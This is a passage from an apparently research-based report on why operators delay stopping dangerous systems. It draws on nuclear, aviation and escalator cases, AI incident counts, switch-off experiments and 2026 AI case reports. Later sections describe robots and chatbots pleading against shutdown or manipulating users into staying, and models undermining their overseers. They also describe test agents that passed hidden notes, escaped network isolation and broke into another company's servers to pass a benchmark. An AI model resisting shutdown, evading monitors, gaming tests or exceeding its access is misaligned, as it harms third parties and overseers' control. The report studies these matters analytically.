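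Cost can also affect a decision through the other causes. NRC officials asked for proof that the nozzles were cracked, and that demand seemed more reasonable the more a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. None of them said that the company's money mattered more than the public's safety. People who dislike a conclusion often ask for better evidence without noticing why. An investigator who lists "insufficient data" as the cause records what the officials said, but may miss why the data seemed insufficient.

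However, some of the causes would have been present even if stopping had cost nothing. The manager on Piper had no authority over Tartan. The FAA's engineers didn't know about Boeing's simulator test, and a regulator with no concern for Boeing's finances would have made the same optimistic assumption about pilots. Better information might have grounded the MAX months earlier. At Davis-Besse, the NRC already had enough information to draft an order, so more information might have made little difference.

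In the Davis-Besse and MAX cases, public regulators hesitated even though they would have lost no revenue from a stop. The NRC had made limiting the operator's costs part of its own goals. By grounding the MAX, the FAA would have cast doubt on an aircraft it had approved as safe. Giving an outside body the power to stop a system removes the most direct financial motive for delay, but that body may adopt the operator's concerns or have its own reputation to protect.

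Neither regulator recorded its reasons well. After the MAX review, the inspector general told the FAA to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet, according to HSToday. Without a record made at the time, investigators must depend on officials' later accounts, and officials have reason to recall their technical doubts rather than the company's phone calls.

### Hindsight and the missing investigations

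Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Meserve accused the Inspector General of "Monday-morning quarterbacking", because the staff had been deciding about cracks and didn't know about the hole in the lid. His objection is fair, since the decision about the cracks turned out as the staff predicted. If the lid had been sound, few people outside the industry would have heard of the decision.

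The objection doesn't excuse the whole decision, though. The draft order, the three votes for it and the unmet safety principles all date from before anyone found the hole, so they don't depend on hindsight. Inspections also find problems that nobody has predicted, so a calculation that covered only the known cracks left out part of the benefit of stopping, as would any calculation limited to known dangers.

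Investigators may disagree about how much harm a delay did. If acid had been corroding the lid for years, the hole was already large in December, and the extra weeks exposed the public to a danger that an earlier inspection could have revealed. But in 2007 NRC inspectors learned of an analysis that FirstEnergy had commissioned for an insurance dispute, which concluded that the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks. In that case, a December shutdown might have prevented most of the damage. FirstEnergy had money at stake in the answer, and its own earlier report had described a much slower process.

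A more serious weakness is that investigations usually follow accidents. Suppose operators postpone 500 shutdowns, and each postponement has a 2% chance of ending in disaster. About ten disasters will follow, and investigators will probably find ignored warnings and worries about cost in nearly all of them. The same warnings and worries may be present in the other 490 cases, but nobody will report on those. Someone who reads only the ten reports will think postponing a shutdown is almost always reckless, when 98% of the postponements did no harm. Even so, a 2% risk may be far too high if the disaster is large. Readers can't judge that from the reports alone, because the reports don't show how often people took the same risk without harm.

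Investigations occasionally examine a risk that did not lead to an accident. The Senate Commerce Committee found that the FAA had let Southwest Airlines fly dozens of aircraft for several years without knowing whether they were airworthy. But the committee was investigating aviation safety after the MAX crashes, so even this finding came about partly because of a disaster.

Investigations of needless stops are rarer still. In 2013 the FAA grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, after batteries caught fire on two of them, though nobody had died. Investigators examined the battery and how the FAA had approved it, not whether the airlines could safely have kept flying. When a company halts a refinery unit for a leak that turns out to be trivial, it may count the lost production, but no national board investigates whether the staff were too cautious. Accident reports therefore contain many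 missed stops and almost no needless ones, so readers can't use them to work out where the threshold for stopping should be.

The 12 reactors in the NRC's survey are a partial exception, because their operators all received the same warning before anyone knew about the hole at Davis-Besse. For ten of the reactors, the operators inspected or agreed to shut down by the deadline. The operators of the other two asked to run past it. Both reactors had refuelling shutdowns planned for the following months, so meeting the deadline would have meant an extra stop. The head of the NRC's reactor office said that compliance was easier for plants that already had a shutdown scheduled before the deadline. Twelve reactors are too few to prove much, and the two may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the pattern is what one would expect if cost affected the decision, and it doesn't depend on knowing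 which reactor had the hole.

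## Counts and surveys: how often available stops go unused

Accident reports leave out the risks that people took without harm, but most airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights. Researchers can use this data to estimate how often pilots had a reason to break off a landing but landed anyway. The nearest equivalent for AI is a public database of incidents, which, like accident reports, mostly leaves out risks that caused no harm.

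### Landings that broke the rules

A pilot who is unhappy with a landing can apply power, climb away and try again. Pilots call this a go-around, and it remains possible until the crew deploys the thrust reversers that slow the aircraft on the runway.

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is outside set limits close to the ground. It may be too fast, sinking too quickly or off its flight path, or the crew may not have set the flaps and landing gear. Under industry guidance, an aircraft should be stable by 1,000 feet above the ground when pilots are relying on their instruments, and by 500 feet in clear weather. Most airlines require a go-around if the aircraft is outside even one limit below the set height.

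Pilots rarely follow that rule. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, report that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around. The Flight Safety Foundation, which commissioned the project, says that about 4% of all approaches are unstable. At those rates, a million approaches would include about 40,000 unstable ones, and crews would go around in about 1,200 of them and continue to land in the other 38,800.

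Blajev and Curtis took the 3% figure from earlier studies, including a 2011 review of accidents, and heard similar numbers off the record from agencies that track compliance. The figure is therefore old, although Perez still used it in October 2026. It is also an average, and a couple of airlines said their pilots complied almost every time, so such a low rate isn't inevitable.

In many of these cases, continuing to land was probably reasonable. Go-arounds are also risky, and crews reported that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. A pilot who breaks the rule by landing slightly too fast on a long, dry runway may have made the safer choice.

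But the landings also include the most dangerous cases. One analysis concluded that a go-around would have prevented more than 80% of accidents during approach and landing, which make up about 65% of all accidents. Blajev and Curtis concede that such studies are somewhat subjective. If they are roughly right, following the rule is usually unnecessary but occasionally prevents a crash. Pilots who ignore it will usually land safely, just as the operator in the earlier example was usually right to ignore alarms that were 99% false.

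### Why the pilots landed

The Presage Group, a research company, surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world for the project. Each described either their last landing from an unstable approach or their last go-around. About half had done both in the previous five years, and for these pilots the researchers chose the event at random. This made the comparison fairer, because otherwise cautious pilots might have described most of the go-arounds and bold ones most of the landings.

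The pilots then rated what had influenced their decision, on a scale where four meant a strong influence. These are the averages for the pilots whose event the researchers chose at random:

| Influence on the decision | Pilots who landed | Pilots who went around |
|---|---|---|
| Their own experience | 2.68 | 2.61 |
| The aircraft's instability | 1.57 | 2.98 |
| Pressure from colleagues or the profession | 1.81 | 1.55 |
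| Commercial pressure, such as passengers' connections | 1.60 | 1.43 |
| Pressure from the company | 1.25 | 1.27 |

In the survey, pilots who went around differed from those who landed by far the most in how risky and unmanageable the instability had seemed to them. Those who went around rated it 4.20 out of six on average, and those who landed rated it 2.36. Most of those who landed seem to have thought harm so unlikely that even a small drawback to going around would have kept them below the stopping threshold.

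The pilots had some grounds for their confidence. Those who went around were about twice as likely as those who did not to have had a poor view of the runway, or water or ice on it, so pilots to some extent distinguished the more dangerous approaches. In a separate exercise, pilots said they could correct the aircraft's speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet. A rule that requires a go-around at 1,000 feet will seem too strict to someone who believes that.

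Fear of punishment for a needless go-around was rare. Among pilots who landed, only 4% said their company reprimanded people for going around, while 45% said it reprimanded people for landing from an unstable approach. Pilots who landed reported slightly more commercial pressure than those who went around, and the difference was statistically reliable, but both groups rated the pressure as weak. A colleague's prompting may have mattered more. Of the pilots who went around, 56% recalled someone urging the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed.

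These answers all come from memory, and pilots who know they landed safely may remember the danger as smaller than it seemed at the time. Still, pilots who landed tended to agree that they should have decided differently, while those who went around firmly disagreed, so the answers weren't simply self-justifying. Pilots may also have failed to notice commercial pressure, or been unwilling to admit to it even in an anonymous survey. At Davis-Besse, officials likewise gave technical reasons for a decision that cost had probably influenced.

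The researchers also surveyed 128 managers, who knew surprisingly little about the problem. Those who offered a figure for the whole industry guessed on average that pilots complied 20% of the time, and they guessed 34% for their own airlines. Many airlines' monitoring programmes report an approach only if it exceeds more than one limit, although the rules require pilots to go around if they exceed even one. Blajev and Curtis ask why pilots should worry about approaches that managers don't want to hear about.

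About a third of the managers saw a serious risk, but they were more likely than the others to be limited to making recommendations. The survey doesn't show whether cost had made the rest less curious. It may also understate the problem, since only 164 of the 880 people who opened it completed it, and they were probably the more interested ones.

Pilots have more authority than most people who can stop dangerous work, because a captain commands the aircraft and nobody at headquarters can take over the controls. In American chemical plants, as Perez explains, federal law assigns emergency shutdowns to "qualified operators". Other employees have only a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. Since the Chevron fire, California has required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.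 A worker who must persuade a superior may fear the company's reaction more than these pilots did.

Rank seems to affect whether pilots abandon an unstable approach, or "go around". First officers, who are junior to the captain, made up 52% of the pilots who had recently landed from unstable approaches and never gone around, but only 34% of those who had gone around and never landed from an unstable approach. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the pilots who landed were also more likely to say the cockpit's authority structure had inhibited them.

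### What the AI incident records contain

Perez had to work from less complete records than an airline's. He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop coding rules, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

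The models recorded what had stopped each system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer, withdrew or halted the system | 76 |
| A government agency or executive ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked in real time | 32 |
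| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, because the legal or institutional authority was missing | 506 |
| No stop, because the technology was missing | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%. In 340 of those 972 (35%), a stop was available but unused. In the other 632, no stop was in place, though one was possible. Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible in principle.

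On these figures, a stop was available in about 580 incidents, and nobody used it in about 59% of them. The 97% figure for unstable approaches is much higher, but it includes tens of thousands of harmless landings, whereas the database consists mostly of cases in which something had already gone wrong. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI companies are more willing to stop than pilots.

The coding also doesn't record motive. A company may have kept a system running to protect its sales, or because it was unaware of the harm or thought it trivial. The 340 cases therefore can't show how often cost was the reason.

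The 340 cases may include some in which a regulator or court, rather than the operator, failed to act, since Perez's definition of an available stop includes their powers. The figure is therefore not a count of reluctant operators. The 506 cases of missing authority, in turn, may include some companies that could have switched off their own products. If all 506 operators could have stopped voluntarily, the number of available but unused stops would rise from 340 to 846, or 87% of the incidents without a stop.

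That upper figure is certainly too high. Perez's rules put deepfakes and similar material spread through online platforms in the missing-authority group, and switching off the model that made a fake doesn't remove the copies. But the wide range shows how much the count depends on how the coder distinguishes a stop that existed but wasn't used from one that didn't exist.

The two models often disagreed about whether a stop was feasible. They gave the same answer in only 60% of the incidents, compared with 80% for what had stopped the system. Cohen's kappa, which is zero when coders agree no more often than by chance and one when they always agree, was 0.32 for feasibility and 0.46 for what had stopped the system. Kappa can look too low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here for what had stopped the system, but 0.32 for feasibility is still weak support for a precise count.

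Perez resolved the disagreements under rules he had fixed before applying them to the whole set. The rules required him to code close cases against his own argument that stops are usually absent, so the 340 is probably towards the high end of what his definitions allow. He also re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five, where both models had evidently made the same mistake.

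Perez also counts late stops as stops. He lists the grounding of the 737 MAX among the stops that were used, although it came only after the second crash, and he includes Uber's suspension of its test programme after the death in Tempe. But he recorded no stop for the security robot that hit a small child in a Californian shopping mall, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days. Anyone looking for hesitation would have to go back to the individual cases and see when people first had reason to act.

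The largest distortion may come from which incidents get reported to the database. Suppose operators face 2,000 real dangers and stop the system in 1,800 of them. If people report 5% of the stops and 80% of the 200 failures to stop, the database will contain 90 stops and 160 failures. Operators will appear to leave an available stop unused 64% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Perez acknowledges this bias, and nobody knows what share of all AI incidents the database captures.

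He found that something stopped the system in 32% of incidents involving systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, compared with 18% of those involving tools that didn't act for themselves. This is mildly encouraging. Institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or the machines may do things that are harder to ignore. But only 120 incidents involved these more autonomous systems, many of them vehicles and robots, and the models agreed less often about a system's autonomy than about what stopped it, so the result is a poor guide to how a company would treat a profitable software agent.

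### Two accidents on the same escalator

Bystanders lose almost nothing by stopping an escalator, but they may still not do it. In the accident near Boston in February 2026, about a dozen people walked past Steven McCluskey before a passer-by called the emergency services roughly 18 minutes after he fell, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Perez notes that two people pulled at him briefly before moving on, but neither pressed the stop button. They may not have thought of it, or may not have known they were allowed to use it.

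In the July accident, the rider ahead of the trapped woman pressed the button, and the woman escaped with a hand injury (WHDH, *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station*, 2026).

What riders stood to lose by pressing the button explains neither case well. They had as little to lose in February, when they left it alone for more than twenty minutes, as in July, when somebody pressed it within about two. The transit authority's publicity campaign may explain the difference, but the circumstances also differed. McCluskey fell before five in the morning and, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, soon lay motionless, so some of the people who passed him may not have realised what had happened. In July, someone was close enough to press the button.

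Riders had also used these buttons before the campaign. CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned* reports that when an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station suddenly ran backwards in 2021 and injured nine people, a passenger found the button and pressed it. People were screaming and falling over one another, so it was clearly an emergency. In June 2026, passers-by stopped another escalator that had trapped someone by their clothing, and firefighters freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

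People may also be more likely to use a stop when doing so is part of their job. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes a passenger who fell backwards while taking a cart up an escalator. The station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds later. A manager knows where the controls are and doesn't have to wonder whether somebody else should use them.

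A few accidents can't show how often bystanders act, especially when the worst ones attract the most attention. Perez cites research by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who watched security-camera footage from several countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. A fight differs from an escalator accident, but the finding suggests that what happened in February was unusual. People also press alarms when they shouldn't. Perez reports that one railway operator recorded 219 deliberate misuses in a single year.

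The February accident is a reason not to treat every unused stop as evidence of greed. An executive who leaves a harmful AI system running may not have recognised the danger, or may have assumed that stopping it was somebody else's job. Clear instructions might be enough to change that executive's behaviour, as they may have been for Boston's riders. They would have much less effect on an executive who already understands the danger and expects to lose $50 million by stopping.

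## Experiments and exercises: how people behave at the switch

Incident counts can't show whether an operator missed the danger or saw it and had too much to lose by stopping. Experiments can separate the two, because the researcher controls what participants know and what they lose by stopping. But researchers have seldom varied how much people lose by stopping a machine. In the best-known switch-off experiments, participants had a different reason to hesitate, because the machine asked them not to switch it off.

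### Robots that ask to stay on

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues had people play a code-breaking game for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with an expressive face. Participants knew that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot begged them not to. To switch it off, they had to turn a dial, and the robot's speech slowed down as they turned it.

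All 38 participants in the analysis switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds if the robot had been agreeable and played well, and 11.8 seconds if it had been disagreeable and played badly. Each group had only eight or eleven people, and the researchers warned readers to treat the results with great care.

Eleven years later, some people did leave a robot on. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, tested 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then said they could switch it off if they liked. The robot protested to 43 of them that it was scared, and 13 of those people left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Whether the robot had been chatty or businesslike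 made no clear difference.

Switching the robot off was optional, so the 13 people who left it on were not disobeying anyone. Some felt sorry for the robot, but others were curious about what it would do next or were afraid of operating it wrongly.

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, removed that ambiguity by telling 106 students at the outset to turn a Nao robot off at the end of the task. When the students reached for the button, the robot said it was afraid of the dark, and 35 students left it on. Some students had supervised the robot, some had worked with it as an equal and some had only talked to it. According to Őrsi's thesis, *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (2024), between 29% and 36% of each group left it on.

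| Experiment | What the experimenter said | What the robot did | People who left it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Switch it off now | Begged | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | Protested | 13 of 43 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | Stayed silent | 1 of 42 |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off when you finish (said before the task) | Protested | 35 of 106 |

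If a third of people were inclined to spare iCat, the chance that all 38 participants would switch it off would be less than one in a million, so luck can't explain why nobody left it on. One possible reason is that Bartneck's participants got the order when it was time to switch the robot off, while Őrsi's had got theirs before they met the robot. A fresh order from someone else may be harder to ignore. But the robots and the countries also differed, so this is a guess.

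None of these people was in the position of an operator facing a costly stop. Switching the robot off caused them discomfort at most, and leaving it on endangered nobody. By the earlier formula, leaving it on wasn't a mistake, because any reluctance outweighs a harm that can't happen. The experiments do show that stopping a machine can be uncomfortable for the person who does it, and no company would think to enter that discomfort in its accounts.

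The way a machine stops may change that cost. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm seemed to watch, and then to press its off button. For some students, the motors all cut out at once, and most of them described the arm as having died. For the others, the arm folded up slowly before shutting off, and most of them said it "went to sleep". The researchers measured impressions and didn't test whether anyone would refuse. Still, a gradual shutdown may be easier on the person who orders it as well as on the equipment.

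### Chatbots and AI agents

Most AI systems have no body, which probably makes them easier to switch off. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), participants compared pairs of imaginary AIs that differed in 11 features. A human-like body was among the features that most increased their moral concern, but so were social abilities that a chatbot can display, such as recognising emotions and cooperating. The paper also cites research in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, felt guilty about causing its "death" when they deleted the app.

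Companies can use such feelings. The 2025 paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* describes an experiment in which participants chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Some replies pressed them to stay, for example by pleading or by implying that they needed the chatbot's permission to leave. All six tactics tested kept people talking longer than in the control conditions, according to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025). Some participants felt guilty and others angry. Five of the six companies that the researchers examined used such tactics.

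Closing a chat is a very minor way to stop an AI system, and the users lost nothing by doing it. But with larger systems too, a company that benefits when people stay can also design what happens when they try to leave.

People who use AI agents at work seem readier to intervene. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary. This is self-reported, and it is also the easiest case for stopping, because halting a coding agent delays its user by a few minutes and the same user has to clean up if the agent breaks something. The attention needed to follow the agent mattered more than the delay. One participant said that following an agent too closely turned "a user benefiting from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI".

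### Overseers who see nothing wrong

People who watch a reliable system tend to stop checking it, which psychologists call automation complacency. The driver of Uber's test car, who was looking at her phone, is an extreme case. Perez describes exercises in which AI models undermined the people overseeing them. The evaluators had grown inattentive and trusting, which helped the models succeed as much as their own skill did.

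But checking doesn't always help. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code with defects that caused no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, yet never produced the evidence that would have exposed such a defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They detected far more defects in some tasks than in others but were about equally confident in every task.

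This differs from complacency, because these people kept working at their task. It may be harder to correct, since an overseer who has run a dozen tests can defend a decision to continue, both to a manager and to themselves. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to stop a system when stopping would hurt them. The result is still relevant to reluctance, because an overseer who sees no danger will leave the system running, just as one who sees it and keeps quiet will.

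### Sticking with a failing project

Newman argued that the people in charge of an AI would underestimate its danger because they have so many reasons to keep it running. The closest experiments are on escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action. In Barry Staw's 1976 study, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, participants played a manager deciding how much more of a company's money to put into an investment that had done badly. Some had chosen the investment themselves, while for others somebody else had chosen it. Those who had chosen it themselves put in more money.

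The effect has a mixed record in replications. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no sign of it among 365 participants, who instead invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists that failed replication alongside a 2022 experiment by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. Personal responsibility may well make people persist, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on heavily.

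Most escalation experiments also use hypothetical scenarios, but some evidence comes from working managers. Kenneth Dunegan, a management researcher, tested Staw's ideas inside a functioning organisation and found conditional support for having someone other than the person who started a project decide whether to continue it. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that an earlier mistake affected how far the managers escalated their commitment to the next project. The effect depended on whether they had persisted with a bad project or abandoned a good one. If an operator has wrongly left an AI system running or wrongly shut one down, that mistake may therefore influence their next decision.

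Even a strong escalation effect would explain only part of an operator's reluctance to shut down an AI system. The manager in Staw's scenario has already lost the money and gets nothing back by persisting. An AI company would lose future revenue by stopping, so it has a sound financial reason to continue, and escalation would add to that. The experiments also measure how much people invest, so they leave Newman's claim about how people estimate danger largely untested.

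In three experiments, one with a standard escalation task and two based on poker, Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) asked some participants to plan in advance to think carefully at a critical point. Those participants were less likely to stick with a failing course, which suggests that some persistence comes from not reconsidering. Such a plan would be less likely to change the decision of an operator who has already reconsidered and still expects to lose by stopping.

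### Blame for acting and for doing nothing

Many people judge harm caused by acting as worse than the same harm resulting from doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. Suppose a hospital's AI system might be giving dangerous advice. If a manager switches it off and a patient dies in the confusion, people may blame the manager more than if the patient had died because the system stayed on. A related tendency is status quo bias. *Revisiting the status quo bias*, by Xiao, Piara and colleagues, describes it as a general preference for continuing with an option already chosen. Both biases favour leaving a running system on.

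But omission bias can reverse when earlier results were bad. Psychologists asked people to compare a sports coach who made changes with one who didn't, after both got a bad result. When participants learned that earlier results had also been bad, only 31% thought the coach who made changes would feel more regret. Other researchers have replicated this reversal. The participants were judging someone else's regret in a story, which is very different from deciding whether to shut down a system. Still, the result suggests that doing nothing feels safest before the first accident and much less safe after it. That would fit the foreign regulators who grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, although they also had more evidence by then.

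### RAND's exercise with rogue AI agents

Exercises are less controlled than experiments, but they can involve more realistic decisions and more experienced people. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants played the senior officials who advise the President on national security. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

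At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were now spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

The response participants wanted depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war that called for moves to pre-empt China around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The country could hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, so participants also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as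 isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from the attack, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. Private companies owned the machines, and many of the robots might have come from abroad. Some participants wanted shutdown switches physically built into products, in case an attacker had taken over the software. In two runs, participants worried that putting switches in so many products could threaten security and civil rights.

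Participants also expected a shutdown to have serious social and economic side effects, and asked for estimates of them. They wanted plans for switching off the vulnerable parts without catastrophic harm to residents, and backups for finance, food and health care. No such preparations existed in the game, and real-world preparations are limited too. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response.

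Not knowing whether more attacks were coming inclined the participants towards aggressive prevention rather than waiting, even if the prevention was itself disruptive. This is consistent with the rational case for delay, which is weak when a real danger may soon become irreversible.

The exercise doesn't show that officials would readily shut down a dangerous AI. The participants faced 26 deaths and an obvious emergency, and the machines they proposed to switch off belonged to other people. They had no sales or careers at risk and wouldn't have faced lasting blame for a false stop. The exercise also focused on what officials would need, so the report describes discussions and doesn't count how many people would have ordered a shutdown. They held back in large part because they had no usable stop mechanism.

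### An experiment that varies the cost

A better experiment would vary only the cost of stopping. Suppose each participant earns $20 by running a simulated AI service. An alarm goes off, and everyone knows there is a 30% chance that it is real. If it is real and the service keeps running, the operator loses $10 and other participants lose $30 in total. Stopping always prevents both losses, but it costs the operator $2 in one group and $8 in the other.

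| Cost of stopping | Society's threshold | Operator's threshold | Best choice for the operator at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5% | 20% | Stop |
| $8 | 20% | 80% | Continue |

Society gains from a stop in both groups, but an operator who cares only about money gains from it only in the $2 group. The difference in how often the two groups stop would measure the effect of cost. If 70% of people stopped when it cost $2 and 50% when it cost $8, the researchers would need about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A further group that could stop for free would show how many people fail to stop for reasons other than cost.

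Small changes to the experiment would test the other explanations. To test Newman's claim, the researchers could replace the stated 30% with an ambiguous activity log and pay people for accurate estimates of the danger. If those facing the $8 cost gave lower estimates from the same log, the cost would have affected their beliefs as well as their choices. To test for omission bias, the service could shut itself down after an alarm unless the operator pressed a button to continue, with the same payoffs. Letting some operators choose the service would test the effect of responsibility.

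An experiment on students with eight dollars at stake is weak evidence of how executives behave when their careers are at stake. Exercises can recruit participants who are closer to the real decision-makers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals exploited a fictional AI model that the government had backed. With enough sessions, organisers could vary how much the government had staked on the model, though the players would still lose nothing of their own.

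A company could go further by ordering surprise halts of a live but unimportant service. It could randomly choose which teams would have the lost sales counted against their results, and tell every team beforehand which rule applied to it. Comparing how quickly the two groups stopped would show how a real cost affects people who run real systems. The cost would have to be modest, because a company that is reluctant to stop in an emergency is unlikely to give up much revenue for an experiment.

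## Case reports: decisions to stop or keep running AI systems

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies decided whether to stop AI systems, with far higher stakes than researchers could create in an experiment. Anthropic withdrew two models that it believed were safe, because the US government had barred many of their users. OpenAI let a test continue after staff had found AI agents misusing its network, and two weeks later its agents broke into another company. Both cases are unusually well documented, though the companies wrote much of the public record themselves.

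### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a stop the developer opposed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Fable's filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, while Mythos ran with some of the safeguards lifted.

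Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received the directive barring foreign nationals from both models. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality; if it had, it might have kept serving Americans. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

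In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had described, only verbally, a way around Fable's safeguards that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt almost all new releases, because nobody yet knows how to build a model that resists every such trick.

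The comparison with other models implies that *e* was small, since a stop prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But any developer can make this argument by pointing to the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop. Anthropic was also losing business when it made the argument. The argument may still have been right, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders judge.

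The directive changed what Anthropic stood to lose by continuing. Let *F* be the operator's loss from defying an order. It then gains from stopping when

*a* × *p* × *e* × *L* + *F* > *b* × *C*

If *F* is large enough, a company will stop even if it thinks the probability of harm is zero. An outside order can therefore make a reluctant operator stop without changing its view of the risk, whether or not the official who gives the order is right.

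This stop was probably less disruptive than a later one would have been. Fable had been public for only three days, so customers had little time to come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available as substitutes. Still, Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and by the next day Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that nobody could use either model. This weakens any developer's claim that it can't withdraw a popular model quickly.

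The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic trained a new filter in the meantime, which may have fixed a real weakness or may only have been a condition for ending an unwarranted shutdown.

Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", and that this directive didn't meet that standard. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and suggests that AI companies consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality. If developers build those checks, a similar order would cut off fewer users and cost the developers less.

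That month OpenAI also complied with the government, although it had not been ordered to. It delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest, at the government's request, which Perez says rested on voluntary agreements. OpenAI had less to lose than Anthropic because customers had not used the model and so could not yet depend on it.

### The test that OpenAI let run

In June, the government focused on models that customers could use, but the next serious incident came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

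OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability, and had tried to cut the test off from the internet. The agents could install programs through Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's own network. They learned to leave each other notes in it, and then to reach the internet through it.

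In August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on an attack that AI agents carried out between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and copied four private code repositories. They were mostly looking for a way to pass the test. No model OpenAI had tried had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Perez, citing *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says about 1,200 agents were on the board, of which 700 joined the attack.

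OpenAI had several chances to stop before and after the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not learn what it meant |
| 27 June | Responders traced a network alarm to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
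| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Nobody noticed the new escape | Testing continued |
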